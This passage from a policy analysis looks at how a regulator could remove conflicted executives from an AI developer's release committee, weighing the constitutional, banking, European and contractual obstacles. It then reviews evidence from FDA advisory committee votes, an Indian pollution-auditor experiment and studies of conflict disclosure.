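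1. Does the law substantially impair the contract? Courts consider how far it undermines the bargain, upsets reasonable expectations and prevents people from protecting or restoring their rights.
2. If so, is the law an "appropriate" and "reasonable" way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose?

A state law that kept the chair out of a vote would probably pass the first step, because the chair's pay would stay the same. Cancelling a bonus the company had already promised is a greater impairment, since the chair can't restore it. But the $300,000 bonus is only about 8% of the $3.7 million the chair would otherwise receive that year in salary, vesting shares and bonus. Even if a court considered the loss substantial, preventing disasters is a significant purpose, and courts defer more to the state when the contract is between private parties, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes.

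States sometimes lose these cases. In *Allied Structural Steel v. Spannaus* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that made some employers pay more towards pensions when they closed an office there. The Court objected that the law imposed a sudden and severe cost on a narrow group of employers who had no reason to expect it. A law that wiped out the chair's $6 million of unvested equity would invite the same objection. The state could avoid most of the problem by covering only contracts signed after the law passed, because the Contracts Clause protects existing contracts.

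Congress has more freedom than the states to change existing arrangements. When a federal economic law does so, the Due Process Clause generally requires only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. R.A. Gray* (1984), the Court upheld charges on employers who left certain pension plans, including those who had left months before Congress passed the law.

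The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes property. For most regulation, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. A recusal should easily pass this test because the recused chair keeps every share. Contracts don't much help someone challenging the recusal either, since people can't escape a valid federal law by agreeing to something it prohibits.

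Forcing the chair to sell shares would be harder to defend. If the company is unlisted and buyers want a 25% discount for a quick sale, the chair would get $10.5 million for $14 million of vested shares. Federal tax on the gain could take about $2.5 million of that if the shares originally cost almost nothing. The tax would have come due eventually, but the order would have caused the $3.5 million loss from the discount.

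Forced sales have some precedent. In 1961 the Supreme Court required the chemical company du Pont to sell its 23% stake in General Motors, but that holding had been found to violate competition law, whereas the chair has broken no law. A court would be more sympathetic if the law let the chair choose between selling the shares and leaving the committee, allowed plenty of time and required a fair price. Congress could also copy section 1043 of the tax code, which lets federal officials postpone tax on assets they sell to resolve a conflict if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds.

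### How banking law overrides severance terms

Since 1990, 12 U.S.C. § 1828(k) has let the FDIC prohibit or limit "golden parachutes", which are payments that depend on an executive's departure from a troubled bank. According to FDIC (2024), a bank counts as troubled if, for example, examiners rate it 4 or 5 on their five-point scale. The ban depends mainly on the bank's condition, so an executive can lose severance even if they did nothing wrong.

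The Code of Federal Regulations' *Golden Parachute and Indemnification Payments* (2023) allows several kinds of payment:

- qualifying pensions and genuine deferred pay;
- payments under a severance plan that treats eligible staff alike, up to 12 months' base pay;
- severance that a state or foreign law requires employers in general to pay;
- payments that regulators approve, including up to 12 months' salary after a change of control.

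An executive or bank seeking approval for a payment on the executive's departure must show that it knows of no reasonable basis to believe that the executive committed fraud or was substantially responsible for the bank's troubles. The FDIC's *Regulation of Golden Parachutes and Other Benefits* (1996) says that a payment barred when the executive leaves is "prohibited forever", so the bank can't make it even after recovering.

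After Reliance Bank dismissed Jerry Von Rohr, an executive, he claimed more than $400,000 for a year that he said remained on his contract, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2016). The FDIC told the bank that the payment would be a golden parachute, so the bank refused to pay and Von Rohr sued. His claim for breach of contract failed because a federal appeals court held that the FDIC's decision had made payment "impossible", as Bank Director reports. In a later case, another appeals court rejected an executive's claim to a benefit for leaving after a change of control, according to Justia's *Bunn v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2018).

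Companies can't necessarily avoid limits on severance by having someone else pay. The Texas Bankers Association describes a ruling that let the FDIC limit severance from a healthy bank under an agreement with a troubled one. Congress has given similar powers to the regulators of farm credit and housing finance. But under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition and withholding of executive compensation*, the housing finance regulator cannot set a specific level of pay. An AI regulator could likewise be allowed to block an obstructive severance term without controlling salaries generally.

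Severance limits at banks stop a failing institution from giving away money that the deposit insurance fund may have to replace. Congress would need a different justification for limiting severance at AI developers. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi, so it could easily afford the chair's severance. The better reason for blocking payment would be to stop someone who hid a conflict from profiting when the regulator removed them, but that wouldn't justify withholding severance from someone who disclosed everything.

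Banking rules on indemnities, which are promises to cover a person's legal costs or penalties, apply to healthy banks too. A bank may not reimburse an executive for a federal regulator's fine, or directly reimburse the legal costs of a case that ends in the executive's removal. It can buy insurance for legal costs but not for fines. Its board can advance the costs of a defence if it finds that the executive acted in good faith and the executive promises to repay any amount that the rules later prohibit. The executive may present the request for an advance and answer questions, but must stay out of the board's discussion. Banks therefore already use this kind of recusal, which is very close to the briefing in the draft order.

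An AI company should be allowed to pay the chair's legal fees in a no-fault case, because otherwise only rich executives could challenge a mistake. It should not be allowed to pay the chair's fine for hiding the bonus, because the fine would then deter nobody.

### Property and business rights in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights both protect property, and the protocol also binds Britain. Governments can still control how people use property if they strike a fair balance between the interests of the owner and the public. Future income generally counts as property only once a person has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it, so a bonus tied to a model that has not launched gets little protection.

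European human rights law limits how much of a severance payment a state can take. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), a civil servant lost her job after more than 30 years, and Hungary taxed the upper part of her severance at 98%, which took about 52% of the whole payment. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was excessive and violated her property rights. A European version of the American severance ban would therefore need exceptions for long-serving staff, and probably for anyone not at fault.

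The developer could rely on Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, including freedom of contract. Laws can limit this freedom if the limits are proportionate. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a government could in principle block mass redundancies. But it rejected Greece's version of this power because criteria such as "conditions in the labour market" were too vague for employers to predict a decision. A law that let officials exclude anyone with an undefined "conflict" would be open to the same criticism, while a ban on launch bonuses for voting members would be precise enough.

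### Investors, founders and suppliers

An order to a developer can control how the developer uses its own rights, such as by requiring it to change a committee's membership, withhold papers from someone or waive confidentiality. The order can't by itself make an investor sell shares or a supplier continue a contract, because they are not parties to it. The regulator would need a separate power over them, or a rule against knowingly helping the developer evade the order.

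An investment fund may have a contractual right to nominate one of the developer's directors, and its nominee may also sit on a rival's board. A regulator could order the developer to exclude that nominee from safety discussions without removing the fund's right to a board seat. The order should also cover any replacement the fund nominates, because the replacement could have the same conflict.

Investors can also make it expensive to change a company's management. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit structure, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. A future contract could entitle an investor to repayment if a regulator removed a particular executive. American bankruptcy law generally blocks contract terms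 that cancel an agreement because one side has entered bankruptcy. An AI law could similarly block any term that penalises a developer for complying with a removal order.

Founders' votes are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and its founders control the election of the other three (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

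If a regulator kept chief executive Dario Amodei out of a release decision, he would still have his vote on who fills those three seats. Suspending that vote would leave six founders, including his sister, in control. There is precedent for a suspension, since American bank removal orders stop people from voting for a bank's directors. A suspension would also be easier to defend than a forced sale, because the Class F share carries no right to dividends or other economic benefits. The founders could still argue that control itself has value.

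The position may change when most of the founders leave and their special share ends. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors on such a board only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. It is unclear whether a no-fault order would count as cause.

Moving a release decision from the chief executive to Anthropic's directors looks simpler. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on releases. But Delaware law puts a company's affairs under its board's direction, so the directors could take over a release decision without breaking any agreement with shareholders.

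A regulator's order recusing the chair would not excuse a developer from its cloud contracts, so the substitute and the remaining members would face the same financial pressure to launch. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. It has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion "regardless of actual usage".

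A supplier may also have the right to end its contract. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX, whose xAI division is a competitor, on 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If SpaceX disliked a change in Anthropic's management, an order addressed to Anthropic could not stop SpaceX from ending the contract.

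Contracts with independent evaluators are easier to deal with. A confidentiality clause that stops an evaluator from showing test results to the substitute or the regulator probably exists mainly to protect the developer, so the regulator can order the developer to waive it. The evaluator may still refuse to hand over its own testing methods, or information that belongs to another client, unless the law gives the regulator direct power to demand them.

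### Employees and parent companies abroad

Suppose the chair of an American developer's release committee lives in London and works for its British subsidiary. An American regulator could order the parent company to take the chair off the committee, and the parent could do so by email. But British employment law would still apply if the company wanted to dismiss the chair. That law treats a legal bar on doing the job as a fair reason for dismissal, but the bar probably has to come from British law, so the company might have to rely on the vaguer category of "some other substantial reason". Under EU law too, employees generally keep the protections of the country where they usually work, even if their contract chooses another country's law.

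Conflicts within a parent company are more difficult to address. If a British regulator ordered Google DeepMind in London to exclude an executive at its American parent, Alphabet, DeepMind could stop sending the executive its test results, but it could not prevent Alphabet from overruling its decision. If Parliament had given it the power, the regulator could try to block the model in Britain until Alphabet accepted the exclusion.

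The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that put models on its market. Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can therefore enforce a company's commitment to exclude someone in California from safety decisions by fining the company, without needing any power over that person. American courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so an American statute would need to expressly cover foreign staff and parent companies.

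### Writing recusal into contracts

A statute can avoid many of these disputes by limiting what contracts may contain. California's SB 53 already does this for whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop staff responsible for the most serious safety risks from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further by preventing employees from signing away their rights. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, would do the same, including in agreements to use private arbitration.

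These provisions address a problem seen at OpenAI, which was criticised in May 2024 for exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. Few employees would risk millions of dollars to test in court whether such terms are lawful.

SB 53 contains a small recusal rule. Large developers must give their officers and directors a summary of internal safety reports at least quarterly, but they need not share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. The rule covers complaints, not model releases, and applies without an order from a regulator.

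A law on safety decisions could require every voting member's contract to include terms such as these:

- The member will leave any decision from which the law or an order excludes them.
- Salary and vesting continue during a recusal.
- A recusal is neither a good reason to resign with severance nor cause for dismissal.
- The company may not compensate the member for a bonus that the law prohibits.
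- Nothing in the contract stops the member from giving information to the regulator.

The law could also cancel terms in investors' and suppliers' contracts that penalise a developer for obeying an order. The law should apply to new contracts immediately and give companies perhaps six months to change existing ones. This grace period would reduce the constitutional risk, and most companies already revise executives' pay every year.

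Contract terms would not always work. A developer might never enforce a recusal clause against its own chief executive, so the regulator would need the right to enforce it directly. Foreign courts might also refuse to cancel an investor's rights under a contract governed by their own law.

### OpenAI's committee rights after a share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 but said it had not decided on timing, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on private rights under the contract that establishes its approval right and under the nonprofit's Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

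Selling shares to the public does not end a company's existing contracts, so the approval right should survive by default. It could still end if the unpublished contract contains a term ending it on a listing, if the nonprofit and the company agree to change it, or if OpenAI lists a new parent company that is not a party to the contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights and the nonprofit's Class N powers will continue.

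The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes undisclosed changes difficult. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general any material amendment to the contract, and the nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. But the nonprofit's board can choose to give up the Class N shares, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would be deciding whether to keep a check on a company they help to run, possibly just before a listing that would make its shares easier to sell.

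New shareholders might challenge the approval right if it delayed a profitable model. A Delaware judge held in 2024 that a founder's extensive approval rights at the investment bank Moelis were invalid, but the state changed its law that year to let companies grant such rights to shareholders by contract. The nonprofit is a shareholder, so OpenAI's arrangement looks fairly safe from such a challenge. Putting the committee's right in the company's charter would make it safer, because anyone buying shares could read it and the company could not amend it by private agreement. Even without that change, a stock market listing might make the existing contract public, since American securities rules generally require companies to file their material contracts.

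## What exclusion changes and what it costs

Studies of American drug advisory committees suggest that excluding conflicted members would rarely have changed a recommendation. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India had much larger effects, but it changed who chose and paid the auditors rather than removing anyone. None of this evidence comes from AI developers, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen on a release committee.

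### Votes on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The committee's transcripts record members' votes and declared conflicts of interest, so researchers can compare the two.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter or other committee member declared a conflict. The researchers recounted one yes-or-no vote on a specific drug from each of 76 meetings, excluding people with ties to the drug's maker or a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the overall result never changed.

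Those margins overstate the bias, because removing anyone from a unanimous vote in favour shrinks the margin. Comparing people who voted at the same meeting is more informative. Those with a conflict were 10% more likely to support the drug than those without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). People with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support it, while ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect. However, Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the maker, which is too few to detect much. They suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

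Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, extended the recount to 172 meetings, including some on vaccines and medical devices. At 139 of these, someone had a conflict. Excluding the conflicted voters would have changed seven results, or 5%. Six of the changes would have created or broken a tie. The other would have turned a 9–6 vote in 2007 for giving the vaccine FluMist to young children into a vote against. The two studies largely agree about exclusion, which is reassuring because the FDA paid for this one, whereas Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

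A much larger study did find that some ties to a drug's maker predict votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

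Overall, FDA advisory committee members had a 52% chance of voting in the company's favour, according to The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014). The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company and 84% for those who sat on the advisory board of that company alone. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that members who owned part of only that company were also more likely to vote in its favour.

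A developer's employees typically work for one company and hold its shares, so they are more like these members than like a professor who advises several companies. But the study doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already think highly of its drug.

### Why excluding biased members rarely changed the result

A study of thousands of votes can detect a bias that almost never changes a result. On average, about 13% of the participants at these meetings had a financial conflict, or fewer than two people on a committee of 13. If two members have ties only to the drug's maker, and each is therefore 11 percentage points more likely to vote for approval, together they add an average of 0.22 votes. That will seldom matter unless the committee is almost evenly split, and 34 of the 76 votes in Lurie's sample were unanimous.

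Excluding conflicted members sometimes changes a committee's recommendation. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting, outside their sample, about the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. People who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. If close votes tend to concern the products with the most worrying evidence, an average over all meetings understates the value of exclusion.

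There are three main differences between an FDA committee and the hypothetical release committee:

- All five members of the release committee own equity, so their biases could add up instead of being outvoted.
- The head of research may influence the other members' careers. A recount assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way without the conflicted person in the room, which is more plausible for professors from different universities.
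- The FDA's committees only give advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency followed the advice in most cases from 2010 to 2021, and that when it disagreed, it was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. A release committee makes the decision itself.

All three suggest that exclusion could matter more at an AI developer than it did at the FDA, although nobody has measured by how much.

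### Excluding conflicted people can exclude experts

The best evidence on the drawbacks of exclusion comes from an act of Congress that effectively kept conflicted members off the FDA's committees. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that the members' average expertise fell sharply afterwards and that votes for approval increased, contrary to what someone worried about industry influence would expect. The paper also found that expertise and other personal characteristics predicted votes better than financial ties did. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other explanation, such as a change in the drugs under review, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that neutral members will be more cautious.

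Kyle and Camara's *Experts and Financial Ties* reaches a compatible conclusion by a different method, a statistical model that estimates each adviser's skill separately from their bias. Advisers with industry ties publish more and win more government research grants. In the model's estimates, they are also more skilled and more likely to vote for approval. Removing the ties would change the votes only slightly.

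One FDA meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Still, Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees kept their rate of conflicts to 20% or less, so a determined agency can often find qualified people without conflicts.

The FDA also seems able to exclude individuals without much disruption. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined the 17 most recent meetings of committees that discuss opioids. The FDA invited an average of 29 members to each meeting, and there were 15 recusals in total, about 3% of invitations. It let one member with a financial conflict take part because it needed the member's expertise and considered the interest insubstantial. But the FDA can choose from doctors and scientists across the country, whereas few people outside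 the frontier developers have worked on a frontier model.

Replacing a conflicted expert can reduce bias but lose expertise, and which effect is larger depends on how often the substitute would miss a danger. Suppose a dangerous model comes before the hypothetical committee and the vote depends on one seat. The chair would notice the danger 80% of the time but, because of the bonus, would vote against release in only three-quarters of those cases, and so would stop the release 60% of the time. A neutral substitute who always acts on a danger but notices it only half the time would stop the release 50% of the time, which is worse for safety than keeping the conflicted chair. If the chair's briefing raises the substitute's chance of noticing the danger to 70%, the substitute would stop the release 70% of the time and be the safer choice. These figures are invented to illustrate why the draft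 order keeps the briefing.

### Changing the incentives of pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 of these factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the experiment made four changes:

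1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
3. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

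Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing better firms.

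Average pollution from the factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits.

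The experiment is strong evidence that people can report more honestly when their incentives change, even if they keep their jobs. The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but that comparison was not randomised.

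The results apply most directly to independent evaluators, whom developers would still choose and pay under the FRONTIER Act. A regulator could assign evaluators at random and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. Checking accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, because evaluators may disagree about how to test for a dangerous capability, whereas a smoke reading follows a standard procedure. The regulator must also act on what it learns, because a developer that could ignore an honest report without a penalty would have much less reason to make its models safer. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, about 10% of the factories had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

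The experiment is weaker evidence about a release committee, because an auditor reports a measurement that somebody else can check, while a committee weighs uncertain dangers against benefits. Nobody can pay the committee's members for accuracy if the right answer may not become clear for years.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by having people estimate the value of coins in jars. Advisers who had seen the jars more closely sent each estimator a suggestion. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the estimators were told of this conflict. Estimators who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than those who were not told.

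Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or because they feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair. Either motive could affect a chair who declares a $300,000 bonus and then briefs the committee. The other four members might discount the briefing more accurately, since they can ask questions and know far more about AI models than the estimators knew about the jars. Still, the experiment supports the draft order's rule that the safety lead should send the test results directly to the members.

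People are also poor judges of their own bias. The New York Times describes a study of doctors who attended all-expenses-paid symposia about new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said such invitations would not influence them, yet their prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled afterwards. So a rule that let the chair decide whether the bonus was distorting their own judgment would offer little protection, even if the chair was honest.

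### Delay, recruitment and candour

The draft order's two-week timetable would also delay some launches, and a substitute may need longer than that to understand the test results. Delay matters most when the release itself improves safety, for example by fixing a security flaw. A regulator could reduce delays by letting the company approve substitutes in advance or release an urgent fix before the full hearing.

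Good candidates might refuse a seat on the committee if it meant giving up a bonus or making their finances public. An FDA survey offers some reassurance about publicity, since more than three-quarters of the agency's committee members supported greater disclosure in each of six financial categories. But the survey covered only people who had already accepted a seat, so it left out anyone who had refused because of the disclosure rules.

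Exclusion could increase or reduce candour. A chair who knows that the regulator will receive a recording of the briefing might avoid speculating about a danger, even though the committee may need to hear that speculation. But the safety lead may speak more freely once the head of research has left the room.

### How the alternatives compare

The drug committee figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose each conflicted member of the hypothetical committee has a 63% chance of voting for release, like the FDA advisers with ties to only one company, and each neutral person has a 52% chance. The last column uses the 84% figure for members of a company's advisory board. A release needs three votes out of five unless the table gives a different threshold.

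| Arrangement | Chance of approval at 63% | Chance of approval at 84% |
|---|---|---|
| All five members are conflicted | 73% | 97% |
| A neutral substitute replaces the chair | 70% | 93% |
| Neutral substitutes replace the chair and the head of product | 66% | 87% |
| Two neutral members join the five, and a release needs four votes | 71% | 94% |
| New pay rules remove all five members' bias | 54% | 54% |
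| The original five vote, and a neutral outsider must also agree | 38% | 50% |

The calculation assumes members vote independently, but they would see the same evidence and influence one another, so only the broad pattern is useful. Replacing the chair has a small effect because four conflicted members remain. The earlier example in which a substitute cut the chance of approval from 82% to 68% assumed the chair was certain to vote for release. Exclusion is therefore most useful against someone whose bias is much stronger than everyone else's, or who can sway the other votes.

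Changing pay could reduce the bias of the whole committee without losing anyone's expertise. But the 54% in the table is optimistic, because a ban on launch bonuses would leave the members' equity and role conflicts in place.

Adding independent members also preserves expertise, and the new members may ask questions that employees avoid. But two newcomers can't outvote five insiders, and they may have less obvious ties of their own. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has focused less on representatives whose organisations receive money from drug companies than on conflicts among its scientists.

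Of these options, only an outsider's veto would still work if everyone at the company wanted to launch, but it could also block many safe models. The chance of approval in the table is well below the 54% for an entirely neutral committee, because a release has to pass two tests. An outsider who would be blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for a useful model might be even more cautious. A veto seems easier to justify for the most dangerous models than for every release.

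This evidence strengthens the case for banning launch bonuses and suggests excluding people mainly when their role or stake is unusual. Excluding the head of research would still be reasonable, because the drug studies measured financial ties, not a manager's influence over subordinates.

Better evidence would have to come from the developers. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay doesn't show whether a committee with a conflicted chair would have done the same. A regulator could ask every member, including anyone it had excluded, to record a private vote after reading the test results. It could then recount the votes with and without the conflicted members, as Lurie and colleagues did, and see how often the decision changed. Starting would cost very little, but a useful sample would take years to collect.
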